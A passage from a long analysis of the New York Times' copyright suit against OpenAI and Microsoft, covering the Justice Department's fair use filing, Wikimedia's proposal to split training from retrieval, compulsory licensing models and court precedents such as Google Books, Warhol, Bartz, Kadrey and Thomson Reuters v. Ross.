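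The claim about small AI developers is plausible because a flat fee would be harder for a start-up to pay than for Microsoft, although fees that rose with revenue would reduce the problem. The claim about small publishers is weaker. A publisher that would receive little from licensing would receive nothing for training without a right to payment, and it can use AI tools under either rule. Two independent newsrooms, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, are suing OpenAI.

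The department's remaining reason is national security. Its lawyers say AI can analyze intelligence and improve weapons, and that a rule making models much harder to build would help foreign adversaries whose companies do not have to follow it.

In its filing, the department defended OpenAI only on training and accepted that an answer that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be transformative. Its lawyers added in a footnote that publishers could still sell AI companies special access to real-time or paywalled material. This is one answer to Sulzberger's complaint that OpenAI signs deals while saying it needs no license, because a company can believe that it may train on published articles for free and still pay for a reliable supply of new ones.

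Sag agrees with the department about training but thinks its lawyers separate training from answers too sharply. In a post on his website, he imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He says it would be artificial to ignore those answers when deciding whether the training was transformative. He doubts that this would trouble OpenAI, because a large model that usually reproduced its training text would be a "catastrophically expensive photocopier." Still, if he is right, the Times and the other publishers can use what ChatGPT shows its users as evidence for their claim about training as well as their claim about answers.

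The day after the filing, Times spokesperson Graham James said that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the American creators whose work they stole. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, also quotes him as saying that AI and creators can both thrive if AI companies pay fairly, "as copyright law requires." Like Sulzberger, James warned that free copying would undermine the human work that AI needs. This warning answers the department's claim about public benefit but not its legal claim.

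The department appears to have acted without consulting the agencies that know most about the subject. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, cite unnamed sources who said the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Both offices declined to comment. Fischer and Flynn also found that no career antitrust attorneys had signed the filing, unlike many such statements. Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the News plaintiffs, called the government's argument muddled. All this gives Stein less reason to treat the filing as the settled view of the whole government, though it doesn't make the legal reasoning wrong.

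### The Copyright Office's earlier view

The Copyright Office had been more cautious in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of the two documents, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, notes that the department treats training "standing alone" as highly transformative. The Copyright Office also expected many kinds of training to be transformative, but it concluded that whether they were fair would depend on which works a company used, where it got them, what it used them for and how well it controlled the model's answers.

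The Copyright Office and the Justice Department disagree most about market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if that material copies nothing word for word. Suppose cheap AI-written articles about bridge safety filled the web and readers stopped paying for investigations like the one at Marlow Falls. The Copyright Office was willing to count such a loss against fair use. The Justice Department is not, because the new articles would not use the Times's wording and copyright does not protect a newspaper from competition.

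The department's lawyers called the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare" and told Stein that he owed it no deference. They also mentioned that Shira Perlmutter, who led the office when it issued the report, is challenging her removal. President Trump dismissed her in May 2025, the same month the report came out. Her dismissal has no bearing on whether dilution is a sound theory. Stein does not have to follow either document, but he can use whatever he finds persuasive in each.

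The department has the simpler reading of copyright, since rivals have always been free to win a newspaper's readers by writing new articles. The Copyright Office can reply that no earlier rival could copy millions of articles and then produce competing ones at almost no cost. Anyone convinced by that reply still has to explain why judges should change the rule when Congress could. The department's lawyers say so large a change belongs to Congress. Their national security argument is open to a similar objection, because Congress is also better placed than a trial judge to weigh military needs against authors' rights.

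### Would a duty to pay stop training?

The Justice Department claims only that a licensing system would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. In the same footnote that mentions paywalled material, its lawyers take no position on whether such a system would be financially or logistically feasible. The national security argument would be very strong if a duty to pay meant that American companies could no longer train good models, but the department does not claim this.

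If AI companies had to license only news from large publishers, the requirement would mostly make training more expensive. If a company spent $1 billion to train a model, $50 million in news licenses would raise the cost by 5 percent. The company could pay, spend a little less on computing, or leave the articles out. The publishers' own lawyers say that the models did not need news to learn general patterns. A foreign company that copied the articles without paying would have an advantage, but probably a small one compared with differences in chips, engineers and electricity.

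A license requirement that extended beyond news could do much more damage. Copyright also covers blog posts, product reviews and forum comments, and a court that required licenses for news might have trouble explaining why the people who write those deserved less. Sag says that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs, but "simply won't scale into the billions." Finding the owners could cost more than the fees. If a company spent $2 of staff time on each of 3 billion web pages, it would spend $6 billion before paying anyone for permission. Many owners would never reply, so a duty to get permission would amount to a ban on using much of the web.

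The security argument is therefore a stronger objection to licensing everything than to paying the Times. Fair use leaves some room for this distinction, because judges decide case by case and can consider whether a working market for licenses exists. Sag doubts that existing deals prove there is one. He argues that companies may have signed them to get access to articles or to avoid lawsuits, rather than to buy permission for training itself.

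US copyright law mainly governs copying done in the United States, so a developer facing high costs might also move its training to a country with looser rules. The Times would gain little from that, and the government would have less oversight of an industry it considers vital to defense. This is a more serious worry than foreign rivals' small cost advantage, although moving a large training operation abroad is expensive and would not protect a company from claims over copies it had already made at home.

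A law that the department's lawyers cite in passing would let the government secure a model for its own use without making the articles free. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, when the government authorizes a contractor to use a copyrighted work on its behalf, the owner can seek compensation from the government but cannot sue the contractor to stop the use. The department said that it had not authorized the copying in this case, but if it needed a model for intelligence work, it could authorize the training and pay the owners afterwards. That would not help companies that build models for the public, and the military may depend on their progress.

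Damages for past copying may pose a greater danger to AI companies than future fees. A company can turn down a license that costs more than it is worth, but it cannot undo its copying of articles in 2020. A very large award could take money from the research that the department wants to protect. A judge or Congress could limit the award without deciding that future training should be free.

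## Middle positions: paying only for answers, or at a rate set by law

The Times wants AI companies to get permission for both training and retrieval, while OpenAI and Microsoft say they need it for neither. Some outsiders would let companies train for free but require a license for retrieval. Another approach would make companies pay, but publishers could not set the price or refuse permission.

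### Free training, licensed retrieval

On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked Judge Stein for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. Its lawyers argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. They also said that neither party had closely examined how retrieval disrupts the flow of information between authors and readers. Rijo doubts that claim, and the parties do argue about retrieval in their briefs.

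TecStudio's *Wikimedia entra em ação de IA e copyright com proposta de meio-termo* (2026), a Brazilian report, explains that under the foundation's test, pretraining without a license would be fair if it produced something new and different from the sources, but a company would need a license if its system gave users copies that replaced reading the originals.

The Marlow Falls story shows why the fair use analysis can differ for pretraining and retrieval. In pretraining, the story slightly adjusts a model that people will mostly use for other things, and it would be hard to trace a lost reader to that adjustment. In retrieval, the software copies the story because somebody has just asked about the inspectors. The story then serves much the same purpose for ChatGPT's user as for a Times subscriber, and if the answer is good enough, the Times may lose a visit. The first and fourth fair use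 factors, purpose and market effect, therefore both favor training more than retrieval.

Judges have assessed the functions of a single product separately before. TVEyes recorded television around the clock and let its clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued, but did not challenge the search function on appeal. In 2018 the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein held that showing clients the clips was not fair use, although it accepted that the service was somewhat transformative. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the Justice Department also wants judges to assess fair use one use at a time, so the government and Wikimedia agree on method.

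Wikimedia has its own reasons for wanting this result. Language models help the volunteers who write Wikipedia catch vandalism and find articles that need work, but chatbots that answer from Wikipedia can reduce visits to the site. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of volunteers at 250,000 a month, and the foundation worries about losing the readership that sustains them. Wikipedia's editors also need published sources to cite, which would be harder to find if publishers reacted to free copying by locking up their articles. In a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the foundation warned that blanket fair use could produce "a more closed web" with fewer such sources.

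The foundation also sells AI companies a faster and more reliable supply of its data, though the text is free to use. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* describes paid plans with daily snapshots and a live stream of edits. Free training would not obviously threaten that business, but it would prevent the Times from charging for training.

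Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse the text for free if they credit the source and release adaptations under the same license. Under Wikimedia's approach, the Times could set quite different terms for retrieval, including a fee, and these might conflict with Wikipedia's. If ChatGPT combined a Wikipedia passage with one licensed from the Times, Wikipedia's terms might require OpenAI to let anyone reuse the result, which the Times would be unlikely to accept. OpenAI could keep the passages separate, or give only the facts in new words.

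### Objections from both sides

Copyright owners object to letting AI companies train on their work for free. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, told Stein that training has no transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose would not settle whether it was fair use. It also says that a robust market in training licenses already exists, so free training would take income from its members.

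Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) uses Wikipedia's own troubles to argue against the foundation's position. It quotes Times reporter Tiffany Hsu, who wrote that Wikipedia "is being exploited to train its own competitors." Copyhype argues that judges should count what society loses when AI weakens its sources of information as well as what it gains from new tools. That is fair, but the loss Hsu describes comes largely from chatbots repeating Wikipedia's information to users. If a retrieval license prevented most of that loss, the case for charging for training would be weaker.

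A retrieval license would not prevent all of it, because a trained model can answer many questions without fetching anything. Someone who asks about a famous event from 1975 may get a good answer from the model's parameters alone. If training is free, the Times could therefore be paid nothing for its archive, even when ChatGPT uses what it learned there. The Times could still object if the answer reproduced its wording.

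Charging for retrieval but not for training would also give companies a reason to rely more on training. To avoid paying for retrieval, a company could train a model on each week's articles and have it answer from its parameters. This would be slower and less reliable than looking up the page and would work poorly for that day's news, but it might be good enough for news a month old.

OpenAI has the opposite complaint, since it defends retrieval as well. Axios reports that the company cites studies suggesting ChatGPT's answers are not commercial substitutes for the Times's work. According to TecStudio, Microsoft and OpenAI both say their products seldom repeat an article's sentences. If they are right, a rule against reproducing articles in answers would affect very few answers.

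How much the Times would gain therefore depends on which copy needs a license. If the excerpt the model works from needs one, companies would have to license nearly every answer that draws on a news page, but if only the words on the user's screen do, a company could avoid paying by paraphrasing. Wikimedia's lawyers strengthen the case for the narrower reading in one respect by arguing that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law. The publishers rely on that early copying to claim payment for answers that contain only facts.

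### The law professors in the middle

Several outsiders formally support neither party but still favor one side. Hendrix cites a brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett. They advocated no outcome, but their argument that training licenses are workable helps the plaintiffs.

Matthew Sag, whom OpenAI quotes in its favor, leans the other way on training but wants the court to consider a model's answers when judging the training. A company that kept its model from repeating articles would then strengthen its defense of the training, and a company that did not could lose that defense. Wikimedia's approach protects training more, since a company could lose on retrieval without putting its model at risk.

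Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, two other law professors, filed a joint brief that also supports neither party. They may still have a view on the law, since in 2023 they and Sag jointly told the Copyright Office that training AI on copyrighted works would often be fair use.

### Three ways to set a price by law

A compulsory license lets anyone use a work without asking, provided they pay a rate set by law. American songwriters have been subject to one for over a century. Once a song has been released, any singer may record a cover without the songwriter's permission. A panel of three judges, the Copyright Royalty Board, sets the rate after hearing from both sides. For streaming, the main rate is a little over 15 percent of a service's revenue, and a central body divides the money largely according to how often people play each song. The two sides may agree on a different price,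 but a user who can fall back on the legal rate has little reason to pay more.

Under collective licensing, one organization sells permission to use the work of many copyright owners, so a company can sign one contract instead of thousands. The organization and its customers usually negotiate the price. Because competitors who set a price together may break antitrust law, the US government has long supervised the two largest organizations that license public performances of music, and a federal judge sets the fee if negotiations fail. These two organizations divide the money among owners using records of what radio stations and other customers played. Membership is voluntary in the United States, but some Nordic countries extend such licenses to owners who never joined, often letting them opt out.

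A levy is a charge on a product or business that is likely to involve copying, whether or not anyone can identify the works copied. Germany charges makers and importers of devices such as printers and phones, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds to authors and publishers. An AI levy might take a percentage of a company's revenue. It would be the simplest of the three to collect, but payments would be only loosely connected to particular articles.

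In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory license for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, and owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they began to earn money from a model, at a rate set by a government-appointed panel. A new non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it through organizations representing each kind of work. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, dissented and asked for free training with a right for owners to opt out. The committee put its plan, which would require changes to India's Copyright Act, out for public comment.

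This design answers some of the objections to licensing. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing, which meets part of the Justice Department's concern about small developers. Nobody would have to find the owners of billions of web pages before training began, but the collecting body would still have to find them to pay them, and money for owners who never came forward would have to go elsewhere. Because developers would have to obtain works lawfully, a newspaper could still keep its articles behind a paywall and charge for access.

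In the United States, Congress would have to create such a license, but Stein could order something fairly similar. If he found that the companies had infringed, he could order them to pay for continued use without ordering them to stop. The Supreme Court raised this possibility in 2001, after freelance writers sued the Times and other publishers for putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The justices sided with the writers but said that courts did not have to order the articles removed, and that courts and Congress could draw on existing models for paying authors.

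### What the Times would lose

Each scheme would give the Times a different part of the permission, control and payment that Kopit Levien asked for.

| Scheme | Could the Times refuse? | Who would set the conditions? | What would companies pay for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, licensed retrieval | Yes, for retrieval only | The Times, for retrieval only | Retrieval |
| Compulsory license | No | Lawmakers | The uses named in the law |
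| Voluntary collective license | Yes, by not joining | The collective and its customers | The uses in the contract |
| Levy | No | Lawmakers | A general right to copy |

Under Wikimedia's split, the Times would lose payment for training and much of the threat behind its lawsuit. Most of the Times works at issue are old, and users probably have little reason to have ChatGPT fetch them. The Times could still bargain over new reporting, where an answer is most likely to compete with the article and where a delay or a limit on excerpts would be most valuable.

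A compulsory license would guarantee publishers some payment but take away their right to refuse. The amount would depend on the rate and on how the law divided the money. Suppose AI companies with $20 billion in annual revenue paid 1 percent, or $200 million a year. If lawmakers divided that by each owner's share of the training text, and the News plaintiffs' articles made up 0.1 percent of the text, the plaintiffs would together receive $200,000 a year. The New York Times Company alone spent more than that on its AI litigation in an average week of 2026. If lawmakers instead divided the money by each owner's share of retrieved excerpts, and the News plaintiffs supplied 5 percent of them, they would receive $10 million.

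Publishers would probably resist even a generous rate. In a brief that Albanese quotes, the Association of American Publishers and its allies object to fair use "replacing negotiated exchange with uncompensated use." A compulsory license would compensate publishers but would still replace negotiation. Lawmakers could attach conditions, such as credit and a link, but the Times could not change them when a new product appeared, or withdraw if a chatbot kept misquoting it.

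The two middle positions can also be combined, so that AI companies train on articles for free but pay a rate set by law for retrieval. Such a rate works better for retrieval than for training because a company can record which articles its software fetched and pay for each one. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure what one article contributed to a trained model. But the Times also has more reason to want a veto over retrieval than over training.

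## Is training on news articles fair use?

How much the Times would give up in any of these compromises depends on what copyright law already entitles it to. For training, Judge Stein has to decide this by applying the four fair use factors. Fair use is a defense, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove it. The News plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

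Stein must follow the rulings of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan that hears appeals from his court. The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled on AI training, but it has decided two cases about companies that copied other people's work in bulk to build a search service. One company won and the other lost. Judges elsewhere have ruled on AI training, and Stein may adopt their reasoning but doesn't have to.

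### Whether the copying had a new purpose

The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on how the purpose of a use affects fair use concerned a picture of the musician Prince. Lynn Goldsmith photographed him in 1981. In 1984, Vanity Fair paid her $400 to let an artist use the photograph once as a reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, also made 15 other pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of those 15 to a magazine company for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

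The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. In 2023 seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough, because Goldsmith and the foundation were both licensing portraits of Prince to magazines for stories about him. When a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or nearly the same, the purpose factor of the fair use test will probably weigh against the copier unless there is some other justification for the copying. The justices ruled only on the 2016 license and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could have hung the same picture in a museum.

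The publishers argue that articles and chatbots share the purpose of delivering news. *Warhol* helps them because it held that a new meaning or message is not enough by itself to make a use fair. The decision also helps OpenAI, which accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with web browsing, because the justices required each use to be considered separately. Pretraining alone bears less resemblance to a newspaper, but Judge Stein would still have to ask what OpenAI was pretraining the model to do, and that always included answering questions about the world.

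The Second Circuit's 2015 Google Books decision is OpenAI's best precedent. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without asking their authors. Anyone could search the full text, but for each search Google showed at most three snippets of about an eighth of a page. It also blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece together the whole text through repeated searches. Judge Pierre Leval, who had introduced the term "transformative" to fair use law in a 1990 article, wrote for the court that the search tool was highly transformative. It gave people information about books and did not offer a substitute for reading them.

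Leval also considered a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The student finds it in a snippet and never buys the biography. The author has lost a sale, but only because the student wanted a fact, which copyright does not protect. Leval concluded that this kind of loss does not count under copyright law. OpenAI could make a similar argument about someone who asks ChatGPT what happened at Marlow Falls.

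TVEyes lost in the same court three years later. Its clients paid $500 a month to search recordings of more than 1,400 television and radio channels and play the clips they found. The court objected that clients could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programs while Fox received nothing. Their willingness to pay also showed that there was a market, and TVEyes had taken Fox's share of it.

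Pretraining is closer to Google's scanning than to the TVEyes clips, because the public never sees the copies. In a brief that Rijo quotes, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate." Its lawyers argue that AI companies analyze the works instead of consuming them.

But Google's tool sent people to the books, whereas a chatbot often answers the question itself, so the reader has no reason to visit the source. Google turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks because a few lines might be all that a searcher wanted, and the same is often true of news articles. Leval wrote that the Google case tested the boundaries of fair use, so Stein could decide, without contradicting him, that OpenAI has gone past them.

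### Factual works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the work, helps OpenAI a little because news is mostly factual and the articles at issue were already public when OpenAI copied them. But Leval dismissed the idea that anyone may copy and redistribute news reports because they are factual, and the TVEyes judges repeated his words when they ruled for Fox. The Second Circuit has also observed that this factor rarely decides a case. On this factor, the publishers' case is weakest for bare factual reports, such as the snow totals that OpenAI mentions, because they contain far fewer choices about structure and wording than a long investigation does.

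The amount taken initially favors the publishers because OpenAI copied entire articles. But Google had also copied entire books, and Leval treated this as necessary for full-text search. He gave more weight to how much of each book reached the public in a form that could compete with it. By that measure, OpenAI took very little in training, as long as the finished model seldom repeats its sources. But this factor then depends on ChatGPT's answers, which undercuts OpenAI's effort to have training judged separately from them.

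Neither the nature of the copied work nor the amount copied is likely to settle the case. The law firm Klehr Harrison notes that in the Ross case, the trial judge found that both factors favored the AI company but ruled against it because of the purpose of its use and the effect on the market.

### Two rulings about books, two days apart

American judges have made three main rulings on whether AI training is fair use. The two from 2025 came from the same federal trial court, in San Francisco.

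| Ruling | What the company copied | What its AI produced | Was the training fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 23, 2025 | Books, some bought and many pirated | New text | Yes |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 25, 2025 | Books from pirate libraries | New text | Yes, on the evidence given |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 29, 2026 | Summaries of points of law | Passages from public court opinions | No |

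In the Bartz case, three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Judge William Alsup compared the model to an aspiring writer who learns from books in order to produce something different. He called the training "exceedingly transformative," a phrase Microsoft later used in New York. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would be different if they had. The News plaintiffs make that claim about their articles.

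Alsup treated the copies separately according to how Anthropic got them and what it did with them. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. He held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic had paid for. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep as a permanent library, whether or not it ever trained on them. Alsup refused to excuse that library, saying that a later fair use could not make it lawful to steal a book Anthropic could have bought. The two sides settled before the trial over the pirated copies, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

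This part of Alsup's ruling helps the Times less than it helps authors. On collection, the News plaintiffs mostly complain that software took articles from websites against their wishes, which differs from downloading from a pirate library. The ruling could still matter if OpenAI fetched articles it had no right to take and kept them for purposes beyond training.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. He too found the use highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that, in his view, the authors therefore had to win decisively on market effect, but they had presented no evidence of harm. Even an expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria was more lenient than Alsup about the pirated books, judging the downloads mainly by their purpose, which was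 training.

Meta's victory was narrow. Chhabria said his ruling established only that these thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. He expected that in many circumstances AI companies would need to pay for the works they train on.

#### The disagreement over market dilution

Chhabria wanted to hear the market dilution argument, which the Copyright Office had taken seriously the month before. He thought it could often win against an AI company.

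Judge Alsup had rejected the argument that training AI on books harms authors by leading to competing works. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books, and said copyright does not protect authors from that competition. Judge Chhabria called this a poor comparison in his own ruling, because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

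Chhabria seems right about the economics, but Alsup is closer to the older cases, in which judges mostly asked whether a copy replaced the original's protected wording. Leval's example of the student also supports Alsup's view. If a sale lost to a fact does not count, it is hard to see why a sale lost to an independently worded article should. Stein has to follow the Google Books decision, so dilution is a hard argument to win in his court, although Leval was not considering technology that generates text.

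Chhabria suggested that the argument might be especially strong for news. He wrote that a model that could report accurately on current events might greatly harm the market for newspapers, but he expected less effect on works that people choose for their author. However, a chatbot reports the day's news through retrieval, so much of the harm he described would come from retrieval, which he was not judging.

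His ruling also shows that the publishers need evidence, which the thirteen plaintiffs in the Meta case had not gathered. The Times and its allies have had the time and money to gather some. If the two sides' experts disagree on important facts, Stein may need a jury to resolve the dispute. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the judge would then decide whether the use was fair.

### Why Ross lost in the Third Circuit

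Ross Intelligence, a legal technology start-up that has since closed, wanted to let lawyers ask questions in ordinary English. Its main competitor was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

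Ross then had a contractor write about 25,000 training memos, many based on headnotes. Suppose a headnote stated that an inspector who certifies a bridge without visiting it is liable for the resulting damage. The contractor would write the question "Is an inspector liable for certifying a bridge without visiting it?" and add four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The passage graded great was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software learned from these memos which passages answered which questions.

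Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge who was hearing the case as a trial judge, at first left fair use to a jury because he thought Ross might be building a new kind of research platform. In 2025 he changed his mind and found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a competitor (Bibas, 2025). He identified two markets that Ross could harm, legal research platforms and a potential market for "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

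The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw by using its materials "for a highly similar purpose." Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The panel ruled against Ross even though the company had used the headnotes only for training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the panel as calling training "an intermediate step" toward a competing product and the use "minimally transformative at best."

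The ruling does not bind Stein, because the Third Circuit hears appeals only from Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The judges also limited its scope. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's software was not generative AI, since it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Thomson Reuters had itself asked for a narrow ruling, telling the judges that this was not a generative AI case and that copying for training might be fair in other circumstances, as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports.

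Whether a system is generative matters when judging the purpose of the copying. Ross built a tool for one task, which Westlaw already performed, and conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. ChatGPT has many uses in which it does not compete with newspapers. OpenAI therefore told Stein that its pretraining is distinguishable from what Ross did and is covered by the reasoning in Bartz and Kadrey.

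Copyright owners see a broader lesson in Ross's loss, and Kevin Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The publishers can point out that Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote, only court opinions, which nobody owns. So OpenAI needs to show that the product its copies helped to build has a different purpose from a newspaper's, not just that the copies stayed on its own computers and that the answers use new words.

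The comparison with Thomson Reuters helps the Times only in part. Thomson Reuters could show that lawyers were leaving Westlaw for a company that had set out to win them as customers. The publishers would have to show that OpenAI and Microsoft meant to take newspapers' readers, or did take them, and the relevant documents are partly sealed.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the rule that copyright cannot cover the wording of an idea when very few wordings are possible. A headnote is often hard to phrase without following the judge's own language. Few news articles have that problem, so this criticism would not help OpenAI much even if it is right.

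In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that UpCodes, a website that posts building codes, was likely making fair use of privately written safety standards that governments had adopted as law. UpCodes copied the standards word for word, but it did so to tell people what the law required. The law firm Reed Smith warned at the time that the ruling was "not a green light for AI training." Together, the two decisions suggest that judges there care less about how much a company copied than about whether it was copying to compete.

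Lawyers expect the reasoning in Ross to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use. Stein may be the first judge to decide the question for news.

### Did the models need the news?

According to the publishers' partly redacted brief, the companies' own experts admitted that the models did not need news to generalize, meaning to perform well on text they had not seen. The experts' exact wording may be more qualified, but the admission is consistent with the articles being a small part of a large training set.

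Whether training shares the articles' purpose matters because the Supreme Court, in *Warhol*, described a broad and a narrow sense in which copying can be justified. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose justifies copying because it adds something new without replacing the original. In the narrow sense, a copier may be justified because it had to copy that particular work to achieve its purpose, as a parody has to borrow from the song it mocks. OpenAI relies on the broad sense. The publishers want Judge Stein to find that training shares the articles' purpose, so that OpenAI would need the narrow sense, and then to find that OpenAI did not need the articles.

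In older software cases, courts excused copying when it was necessary. In the early 1990s, the game maker Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. An appeals court excused the copying because Accolade had no other way to reach the technical requirements, which copyright did not protect. Bibas refused to extend this reasoning to Ross because Ross did not have to start from Westlaw's headnotes. OpenAI could also have taught its models English grammar from other text. It told the court that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, which suggests that leaving their articles out was at least technically possible.

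The better OpenAI explains why it needed news articles, the harder it becomes to argue that its purpose was different from a newspaper's. OpenAI could say that it wanted the facts in the articles, some of which appeared nowhere else. If only the Times had reported on the Marlow Falls inspectors, for example, a model couldn't learn what they did from any other text. But copying an article to learn its news and pass it on is much closer to what a newspaper does than copying it to learn grammar is.

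OpenAI's best answer is that it could do without almost any single source. Suppose 1,000 owners contributed equally to a training set. Engineers could remove any one owner's work and hardly notice, so each owner could truthfully say that the company did not need its work. But if all 1,000 withdrew for that reason, there would be no model. Judges already consider what would happen to the market if everyone copied as the defendant did. It seems only fair that they also consider what would happen to the technology if every owner could refuse.

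This argument is a good reply to a demand that OpenAI prove it needed each article. It is less persuasive against a rule that covers only news, because a company that left out news would still have most of the web. It also assumes that copyright owners would refuse to license their work, when many might agree to a price.

#### What the admission implies about value

The same admission weakens the claim that news is worth a great deal to a model. One way to measure its worth is to train two otherwise identical models, one with news articles and one without, and compare their losses on fresh text. Suppose the average loss is 2.000 with news and 2.002 without it. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the model without news gives the true next word a probability about 0.2 percent lower on average, a difference few users would notice. On fresh news text alone, the losses might be 2.0 and 2.2,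 which would mean a probability about 18 percent lower. With these invented numbers, the model would not need news to generalize, as the experts said, but news would make it better at news, as the publishers said.

If news articles were worth little for training, AI companies would pay less to use them. That would not limit what the companies might owe in court in the same way, because publishers can seek statutory damages without proving actual loss. Publishers can therefore argue that the articles were unnecessary without giving up their largest claim for money, though the argument would make it harder to ask for high fees for future training.

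The admission is also a problem for the market dilution argument. Suppose articles about bridge safety attract a total of a million visits a year, spread evenly over 100 articles by human reporters, so each gets 10,000. If AI systems add 900 articles and total visits stay the same, each article gets 1,000. The reporters lose 90 percent of their visits to articles that copied none of their sentences.

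If a model trained without any of the publishers' work would have produced 890 of those 900 articles anyway, each human article would have received about 1,010 visits. Training on the news then accounts for only 10 of the 9,000 visits each one lost. A judge who accepts the dilution theory could still ask how much of the harm came from the copying in this case, and by the publishers' own argument the answer may be small. The publishers could reply that copying from everyone at once should not excuse OpenAI. That is the argument about the 1,000 owners in reverse, and anyone who uses it for one purpose will struggle to reject it for the other.

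### How news differs from novels and legal summaries

People read novels largely for the writing, so a summary of a spy novel's plot is a poor substitute for the book, and copyright protects most of what the reader would have paid for. Many news readers mainly want the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. News is therefore easier to replace than fiction, and copyright protects less of its value. This difference will help OpenAI if Stein counts only losses caused by protected wording, but it will help the Times if he follows Chhabria and counts competition more broadly.

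News also loses value quickly. An investigation attracts most of its readers within days, before a model trained on it is likely to reach the public. Any competition from pretraining is therefore mostly with the Times's archive, and most of the works in the case are decades old. The publishers would have a stronger claim about training if they could show that the archive earns significant revenue, or that models trained on it draw readers away.

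The most useful evidence against OpenAI may be evidence of why it wanted news in particular. The Times alleges that the companies gave its articles special emphasis in training. If engineers did this because the articles were clean, well-edited prose, that would fit OpenAI's account that the model was learning language. If they did it so the model could answer questions about events that people would otherwise have read about in a newspaper, OpenAI would look more like Ross, which chose Westlaw's headnotes because they already served the purpose Ross intended for its own product.

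Other websites often reprint or quote popular news articles, so a training set may contain dozens of copies of an article's main passages even after software has removed the exact duplicates. That repetition could make a famous Times investigation easier to extract from a model than an obscure novel. If the publishers showed that models reproduce articles in ordinary use, the case would be less like Bartz, where nobody alleged that users received copies.

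Under current precedent, OpenAI has the better argument on pretraining, because the Google Books decision binds Judge Stein and Ross does not. That advantage depends on treating pretraining separately from the rest of the product its customers use. The more the evidence shows that OpenAI trained its models to do what newspapers do, the less that separation will protect it.

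## Did the AI companies collect the articles against the publishers' wishes?

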